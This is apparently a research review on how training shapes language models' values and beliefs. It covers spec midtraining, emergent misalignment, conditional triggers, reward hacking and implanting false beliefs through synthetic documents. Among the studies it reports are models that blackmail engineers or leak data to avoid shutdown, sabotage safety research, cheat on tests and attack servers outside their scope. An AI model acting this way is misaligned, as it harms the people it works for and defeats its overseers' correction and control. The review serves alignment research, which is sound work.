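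Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had trained each copy on machine-written documents about its model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other to attachment to American culture. Li and colleagues call this stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. It is a form of synthetic document training, which uses documents written like ordinary text instead of chats.

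After identical fine-tuning, the copies differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents and some general instruction training, but no cheese transcripts, showed their spec's value less strongly. So the transcripts contributed to the effect, and the documents influenced how the model generalized from them. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

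Broad generalization is therefore a poor sign that a model has learned the right value. Both copies acted on a broad value in new domains, but only one would have suited a developer who wanted a thrifty model. Offering each copy a choice between an expensive American product and a cheap foreign one would show more directly which value it had learned.

A base model learns from its pre-training text what is cheap and what is American, so the later training probably connected these existing concepts to the assistant's preferences without changing the concepts much.

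### An email agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, which is harmful conduct by models that carry out tasks with tools. In their tests, a model handling a company's email reads in the messages that the company may replace it. The model could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations each had one question and one answer, so the email task was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations in training.

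Training on documents and then fine-tuning lowered the average rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations in which the assistant also wrote out its reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

The documents helped most when there was little fine-tuning. Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000. At the high end, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning was enough to reduce Qwen3-32B's harmful conduct to nearly zero, and adding the documents made no visible difference. Perhaps enough examples with reasoning teach the same lesson as the documents. The models might also differ in ways this test can't detect, since a score near zero leaves little room for improvement.

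Another comparison gives more direct evidence about concepts. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules to match the second in length. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a rule to excuse harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule forbids. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such misreadings was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

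A model that stops counting its own deletion as a forbidden harm may better understand what the rule is about. But it could also have been using the misreading as an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. In that case, the reasons made the model less inclined to do harm without changing its understanding of "irreversible".

### Correct answers with and without reasons

Anthropic had the same problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which used chats without tools. They doubt that later training taught the behaviour, because blackmail became rarer during reinforcement learning even in a model with no special preparation.

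The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance.

| Further training | Approximate size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
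| Near-copies, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Every answer in the near-copies avoided the harmful action, but training on them helped only a little. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, for example telling Claude that it was deeply opposed to deception. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned from the answers alone. They had also turned off Claude's separate thinking mode, so the reasoning appeared in the visible answers.

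The result for the advice data is more surprising. About 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, even though it differs greatly from the tests because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude explains the considerations but declines to choose the limit, because that decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid.

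Training on scenarios close to the test also didn't improve the model's results on a held-out automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct, whereas the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed.

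The unfamiliar setting does not explain the improvement by itself. Claude had also improved the advice answers by rewriting each one with reference to the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's spec for Claude). When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely below the starting rate. Answers with ethical reasoning may also differ from plain ones in length, tone and how often they mention honesty. A useful control would be equally long answers that reason carefully about something else, such as the budget.

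In an example transcript from before the advice training, a model deciding whether to use an engineer's affair against him noted that this "could be considered blackmail", called it a grey area and went ahead because the stakes were high. In a transcript from after the training, the model considered the same plan, called it manipulative and unethical, and accepted the shutdown. The earlier model had already recognised the act as possible blackmail, so most of the change was in how the model responded to that recognition. The change from "grey area" to "unethical" might reflect a small shift in the category's boundary, but two transcripts are not enough to establish that.

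### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, which is some evidence that the models had done more than memorise it.

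The models hadn't fully applied it to themselves, however. They answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Adding good example conversations didn't close this gap, which remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

The training seems to have taught the models a good deal about a character called Claude and made them act like that character much of the time. This correction is only partial, because a model could have an accurate concept of honesty and know that Claude is honest, but be less honest when the prompt suggests that it is playing a different character.

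Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios, ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and don't fully understand why the documents work better than chats with the same content. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

### Whether the lesson survives more training

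What a model learns in one stage of post-training is useful only if it lasts through the others. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and then gave all four reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless answers. The three trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead. But this reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of conduct the documents recommended, so it did little to push the model away from them.

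Training with a different aim can be much more damaging. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 synthetic documents encouraging compassion for animals. Another model graded its answers to 30 English questions for compassion, and the average score was 60.2%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, the score was 35.7%. When the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 programming examples instead, the score was 65.2%, which was not a significant change.

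One question came from a farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head, but did not mention the horses' welfare. The programming-trained model also suggested culling, but discussed the ethical difficulties and described humane alternatives.

Seawell and colleagues believe that helpfulness training actively displaces the earlier values, but the model may instead have become worse at answering questions in general. The score on their control questions fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training and rose to 78% after programming training. The helpfulness dataset is also known for badly written answers. A model that had learned to give shorter, cruder answers would mention animal suffering less often, even if it still treated suffering as a reason whenever someone raised it. Asking the model directly whether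 the horses' suffering matters would help show whether it has lost its compassion or only stopped expressing it unprompted.

Reinforcement learning lowered compassion scores further, to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with programming prompts. The two runs used different reward models, so the subject matter may not explain the gap. Both scores were well below the starting point, so programming data isn't always harmless either.

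These results are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic used more text, hundreds of millions of tokens compared with Seawell and colleagues' 3,000 documents, and followed it with training towards the same goal. A larger experiment, reported in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), suggests that the later training matters at least as much as the quantity of documents. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make good choices, a second on documents about AI systems that make bad choices, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

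On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies' scores fell in the expected order. On more realistic agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad choices even scored higher than the copy trained on good ones. The documents described fictional systems in particular dilemmas, which may be weaker training than a detailed account of the model's own values. *Model Spec Midtraining* and a follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, both added conversations that demonstrated the values. After this chat training, the Gemini model still showed the traits in new situations.

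Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps following rules it has learned when it is rewarded for breaking them. They taught the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution through documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were stated plainly. After 60 steps of this training, gpt-oss-20b without the constitution gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, compared with 60% for the constitution-trained models. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

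Even the delay had little to do with the rule against harm, because a version trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much. It also made little difference whether models had learned only the bare rules, that the rules bound them because the constitution said so, or that the rules served American interests. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasons prevent misreadings, but they hadn't put their models under this kind of pressure. Preserving America's lead in AI is also an odd reason for not helping someone to hurt people. Khursheed and colleagues ran the training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

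The constitution changed how the models reasoned before giving a harmful answer. In 92% of these cases, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of cases and often gave no justification.

This is more likely to be an excuse than a narrower concept of harm. If the model had really come to classify shivs as harmless, it would have answered the plain requests too, and lost reward for doing so. The training favoured a model that could apply a narrow definition of harm to disguised requests and a broad one to plain requests. A simple check would be to ask the trained model, in a separate conversation, how dangerous a shiv is.

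### Bad code and a bad character

Narrow training can also worsen a model's conduct in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how this didn't appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the apparent purpose of writing the flawed code mattered, much as the apparent reason for the cheese preferences did.

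Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After showing that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most influenced its misconduct.

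The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misbehavior. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

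Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice and do other bad things too. On this account, the model hasn't learned that harm is good, and it can still tell harmful advice from helpful advice, because it has to do so to give harmful advice reliably. However, the method favoured this explanation. The researchers looked for features with an autoencoder trained on pre-training text, so it was suited to finding features that already existed and could have missed new ones that fine-tuning created.

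Fine-tuning the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misconduct on the test questions to 0.1%. Using 120 correct answers about health instead reduced it to 0.5%, but even after more of this training, the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost its understanding of what is harmful.

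Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona overstates how general the change from fine-tuning is. They started with instruction-tuned models and, before fine-tuning them on harmful data, measured how far the activations for each test question were from the average for that data. Questions closer to the data produced more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model without this fine-tuning to act evil, distance had no consistent effect.

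Another experiment tested whether misalignment has a single direction in model activations. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a different model, fine-tuned on insecure code, raised them from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The correlation is probably weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where the pattern was clearest. But the results count against a single evil character that takes over everywhere. They fit better with several bad characters, each more likely to appear in some contexts than in others. Wang and colleagues' own comparison of features suggests that different training data may also strengthen different characters.

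### Misconduct that returns with the old setting

A more realistic form of bad training is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the basic effect in Llama 3.3 70B and found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent it.

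Anthropic then tried to correct the model with ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chats afterwards but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case worked much better. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Models trained this way still cheated, but they mostly didn't develop the broader misconduct. As with the educational requests for insecure code, the model generalised differently when the same conduct came with a different explanation.

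The chat correction worked in one setting and barely changed the model's behavior in the other. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when a user said they were bored on a road trip.

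Mixing harmless chats with insecure code had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When asked to write its answers inside a Python string, which resembled the training code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Models trained on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code could also pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code.

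Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the educational requests that had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on that data was significantly misaligned when a question resembled the training prompts. Inoculation prompts left a similar weakness, and sometimes a prompt with the opposite meaning triggered the misconduct. The quick repair of GPT-4o with 120 examples therefore needs to be re-examined, because the evidence for it comes mostly from standard questions without such cues.

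Correction may fail to spread between chat and agentic work for the same reason. Khursheed and colleagues trained models in programming environments that rewarded cheating, while also rewarding them in conversation for following their constitution, including its rule against gaming tests. These models cheated on new programming tasks as often as models trained without the conversational reward. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this separation simply by adding descriptions of tools to harmlessness training. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in agentic tests improved faster. It may have been treating the presence of tools as a sign that the behavior it had learned in chat didn't apply.

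### What a wide effect says about concepts

When training a model on advice about power grids stops it from blackmailing an engineer, something more abstract than wording must connect the two situations inside the model. They share too little vocabulary for word avoidance to explain the change. The connection could be a concept such as deception, a character who avoids deception, or both.

But training on one behavior can change others without changing the underlying concept, and this wider effect may even depend on the concept staying as it was. If a model already groups blackmail, sabotage and forged records together as wrongs, training it to avoid one can make it avoid the others. The same grouping would let training on insecure code cause bad behavior well beyond code. If training changed the grouping itself, the effects on other behavior might be harder to predict.

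The choice of test cases also limits what these experiments can show about the boundaries of a model's concepts. Nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and a model that commits it usually has the information needed to classify it as wrong. As with the GPT-2 toxicity study, a better test would use a case that the model and its trainers classify differently, such as whether condescension is an insult. Researchers could train the model on reasoned judgements about condescension in online forums, then ask it to classify remarks from workplace meetings and write replies to difficult colleagues. If both its classifications and its replies moved towards the trainers' view, and it still allowed blunt but respectful criticism, that would be good evidence that the boundary had moved. If only the replies changed, the training probably altered how the model uses the category without moving its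 boundary.

A correction that fails to spread is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have the right concept and not act on it. Khursheed and colleagues point out that during a security test in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They had classified the attack correctly, so a better concept of "out of scope" would not have stopped them.

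## Tests of how deeply a trained belief is held

A model can repeat what it learned in training without relying on it anywhere else. Factual beliefs are useful for studying this because a researcher can train a model to accept a false claim, then look for its effects in contexts that don't mention the claim.

### Baking a cake at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believed 24 false claims after training, including that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They measured whether a model used the claim in related tasks and reasoning (generality), whether the belief survived challenge and self-scrutiny (robustness), and whether the model represented the claim internally in the same way as things it really knows.

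Researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights so that the model completes a phrase like "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with "450F". For synthetic document training, they trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The machine-written documents totaled about 20 million tokens and described a world in which the claim was true, with reasons and consequences.

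To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on baking temperature but didn't mention it. The models had to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted and document-trained models usually responded in line with the implanted claim. Edited models mostly didn't, although they might have picked up one isolated consequence of it.

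To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept asserting it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

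The internal test used a probe trained on general true and false statements. In the cake example, implanting succeeds if the probe classifies the 450°F answer as true and the 350°F answer as false. Prompting and document training both succeeded for most kinds of claim. Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter by searching for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way.

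| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Passes, except on absurd claims | Mostly fails | Passes, except on absurd claims |
| Robustness | Often gives way | Fails | Mostly holds, except on some absurd claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads the claim as true | Weak effect | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Stricter probe | Detects the falsehoods | Detects the falsehoods | Misses all the false events from after the model's training data ended, and three of five earlier ones |

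The model may still believe a claim that the stricter probe detects. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary text does, and the probe may have responded to that difference rather than to disbelief.

Document training worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned an inverse cube law of gravity. It used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

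The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that putting a false claim in a system prompt doesn't make a model believe it, so a test on which such a model scores well has produced a false positive. By this standard, the generality tests and the ordinary truth probe are weak evidence on their own, and the robustness tests matter most. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models given extra training to accept facts supplied in the prompt still gave way under push-back more than document-trained models did.

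Slocum and colleagues also compared training on paraphrases of a single description with training on varied documents. The two worked about equally well on direct questions about the claim, but the paraphrases did much worse on the generality tests. A developer who checked only direct answers would have missed the difference.

The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document saying it was false, but this hardly weakened the more plausible beliefs. When they instead trained the model on chats with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, it didn't hold the belief once they removed the instruction, so it seems to have learned only to pretend.

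### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, using 300 in-character answers for each. One was Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". When asked who they were, the models named the right character in 98.4% of answers.

The researchers then placed an outdated claim in the model's own previous turn and replied that many experts disagreed. The model defended the claim only 14.2% of the time, often dropping it while staying in character. It defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's day 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. In separate questions whose answers depended on the outdated claim, the model reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

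Other kinds of training had deeper effects. In one kind, the researchers wrote a short constitution for each character, used DPO to train the model to favour answers that followed it, and then fine-tuned the model on the character's descriptions of itself. They also tested a model that had developed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. The last column of the table below shows how far training moved false claims on a probe's scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

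| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Character constitution | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The bottom row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the misaligned model was tested on different claims. Its shift of 0.28 is for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that training on bad advice only brings out a villain the model could already play, because playing Darwin barely moved the probe's reading, while this training moved it considerably.

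The probe might track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. Defending a claim is also an imperfect sign of belief. The misaligned Llama defended only 35% of the ordinary true statements it had made, but that doesn't show it disbelieved the rest.

### Approving of cheating, then getting worse

Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee that a belief will shape what the model learns next. Inoculation prompting works by telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried to implant that idea beforehand with 56,000 documents totaling about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used. The documents described a future in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests.

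They checked the belief with four groups of tests. The first used direct factual questions and requests for an opinion. The second used related tasks in which the belief could show up, such as designing a way to evaluate an AI system's goals. The third applied the same sorts of pressure as in the cake experiment. In the fourth, the model judged examples of cheating from the training runs, presented either as its own work or as another model's. In all four groups, the document-trained model expressed the belief, or approved of the cheating, significantly more than the original Llama did.

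Jose and Stastny then trained both models by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which made cheating the easiest way to earn reward. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a crime. Training on the documents made the outcome worse. Among the runs that learned to cheat, those that started from the document-trained model ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 for those that started from the original model.

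Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and document training alone raised the score on that test from about 0 to about 0.9. With that test excluded, learning to cheat raised the original model's score from 0.265 to 0.298 and the document-trained model's from 0.298 to 0.432, an increase about four times as large.

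Jose and Stastny's explanation is that pre-training had already linked cheating with being a bad AI system, and that the documents didn't break this link and may even have strengthened it. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote 19,000 more, in which AI systems that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave significantly more answers that appealed to consequences after it learned to cheat, while the original model did not.

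Another possible explanation is that the model learned a slightly different belief from the one it needed. A sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes "and tell us about them", but during reinforcement learning the model exploited loopholes without reporting them. It could have accepted that reporting a loophole is helpful and still associated silent cheating with bad character. The model's approval of its own cheating counts against this, though the approval may have come from a generally warmer attitude to the subject. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the particular cheats might have worked better. They also used only one model and one set of tasks.

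### Beliefs that the training text doesn't state

Training can also instil a belief that the training text hardly mentions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 340 reactions, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

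The test described new situations and offered six replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. They focused on kinds of question not covered in training, such as how the model would describe itself in general, what it would do, what it would remember and why an event had happened. Because there were six replies, a belief's share of the choices averaged 16.7% before training. The trained belief's share rose by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

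Shared wording explains little of this. None of the 576 test replies appeared in the training text, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Replies that most resembled the training text shifted more, by 39 points in one model, but the third of replies with the least advantage in similarity still shifted by 15. Training on neutral reactions didn't reproduce the effect. A general shift towards a positive or negative tone doesn't fully explain it either, because when a model chose a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, it picked the reply expressing that exact belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

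The training also affected answers to factual questions, even though the training text contained no such questions. On questions that both groups could still answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

One control weakens the claim that the models had learned a way of interpreting events. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, only 6.1 points of Llama 3.1 8B's shift remained, and the remainder wasn't specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect was therefore a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. They also didn't test whether contrary evidence would change the models' answers, so the belief's robustness is unknown.

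Adding a single direction to an untrained model's activations reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift. As with the emoji maze, training seems to have used structure the model already had. That may be why a few hundred reactions had such wide effects while 56,000 documents about cheating failed. The reactions fitted associations the models had already learned from human writing, while the documents conflicted with one of those associations.

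### One degree of belief behind many answers

If a model holds a belief, its answers to different questions that depend on that belief should also be consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce a higher result. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

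Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of "yes" depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - \Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

The researchers estimate $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from other cases. Suppose that for one screening question $\alpha_j = 1.386$ and $\beta_j = 2$ (invented numbers). The model then recommends the test 20% of the time when $z = 0.2$, half the time when $z$ is one third, and 90% of the time when $z = 0.6$. An observer can infer $z$ from the probabilities a model states, then use it to predict decisions that were not used to infer it.

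For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision described in terms of costs.

This method usefully avoids treating any one answer as the belief itself. But consistent answers don't prove that a belief is deeply held, since a model skilled at pretending to hold it could also give answers that fit a single number. The weights also don't fully determine the belief. When two models reasoned about a case before answering, the particular reasoning they happened to write accounted for about half of the variation in the probability they then gave.

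### What a test for a corrected concept would need

Slocum and colleagues limit their conclusions to isolated facts, and their tests would need changes to apply to categories. Suppose raters have tried to teach a model that condescension is insulting. The model may learn to affirm that statement, and a truth probe may classify it as true, while the model still classifies "Well done, you managed it all by yourself" as inoffensive. The test therefore has to give the model remarks to sort and can't rely on statements about the category.

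The test for generality applies easily to concepts too. A tester could avoid the word "insult" and ask the model to explain why a colleague left a meeting angry, or to translate a condescending email while preserving its tone. The method of Smolin and Wilder would make this test more precise. The tester would use many such tasks, before and after the feedback, to infer $z$, how strongly the model counts a remark as an insult. If training had changed only the model's labels, the old $z$ would still predict its answers on the other tasks, but if training had changed the category, those answers would shift together.

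A model that knows the right baking temperature should keep to it however much a user argues, but robustness needs a different standard for judging whether a remark is an insult, because the answer can depend on facts that emerge later. The model should change its judgement if it learns that the two people are friends who always tease each other this way, but not merely because a user insists. The test would need matched pairs of good and bad reasons, and a model that never changed its judgement would fail.

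For the internal measurement, a tester could train a probe on open abuse alone and check whether condescending remarks move to the abusive side after the feedback. The stricter probe is less suitable because any detectable difference between implanted and genuine facts counts against the implanted ones. Condescension differs from swearing, and a model with a good concept of insults should represent that difference.

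The test should also include more training, because the belief about cheating failed under further training. A developer could reward the model for apologising after open abuse and see whether it starts to apologise for condescension too. A second copy of the model, trained only to play a moderator who objects to condescension, would serve as a control. If the copy passed a test outside that role, the test would be too easy.

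Values are harder to test, because a model can classify an act correctly without this affecting what it does. Some of Jose and Stastny's questions were about invented facts, such as whether a standards body had published rules for testing AI systems. A model could learn all of these facts without any change in its tendency to cheat. A test of values has to put the value in conflict with another goal, for example by letting the model finish a task faster if it humiliates a slow colleague.

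## Measuring concepts in deployed models with fixed weights

Researchers who implant a belief in a model know what they trained it on, while an auditor of a deployed model usually has only the finished model. But because the weights stay fixed during use, the auditor can ask thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, without any question affecting the next. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember earlier questions and get tired.

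A developer can still change a deployed model by editing its standing instructions, adjusting its filters or releasing new weights under the same name. GPT-4o had five major updates in ChatGPT within its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An auditor should record the exact version and repeat some of the first questions at the end to check for changes.

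### Corrections that last as long as the conversation

A correction typed into a conversation changes the model's context but not its weights, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the product has saved a note of it. To correct the model itself, the developer has to train and release a new version, perhaps using such conversations as data.

A correction in the prompt can still affect more than a model's wording. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions along with false claims, such as that New York is the capital of France. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers measured how strongly the models' activations encoded each of the two possible answers.

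To do this, they copied an activation vector $h$ into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the model's continuation mentioned Paris. If it did, the score $\psi$ was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The dominance of an answer $b$ is the average score over all the tokens $i$ of the reasoning $g$ and all $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L} \sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

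The true answer's dominance minus the false answer's is positive when the true answer dominates. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 with no claim in the prompt and −0.35 with a false claim. Mentioning the false answer without making the false claim, as in "New York is a city", lowered it only to 0.34. In Llama 3 70B, the false claim lowered the difference from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer still dominated.

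Some of this shift may only reflect what the models were writing about, since a model discussing New York will encode New York. But amplifying one answer in the activations steered the model's final answer to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change internal states that influence what the model does.

A model can act on a sentence in its prompt without treating it as something it knows. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this by putting false facts in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's prompt. In one test, the model acted on the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt as its source in only 8%.

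The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the same marked place. They tested the model on facts that weren't in the training data and measured how often it used the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

The researchers also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared much more often when the original model read a false fact in the prompt than when the fine-tuned model did. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt as a source, even in the model's reasoning. This raised the scores again, but they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

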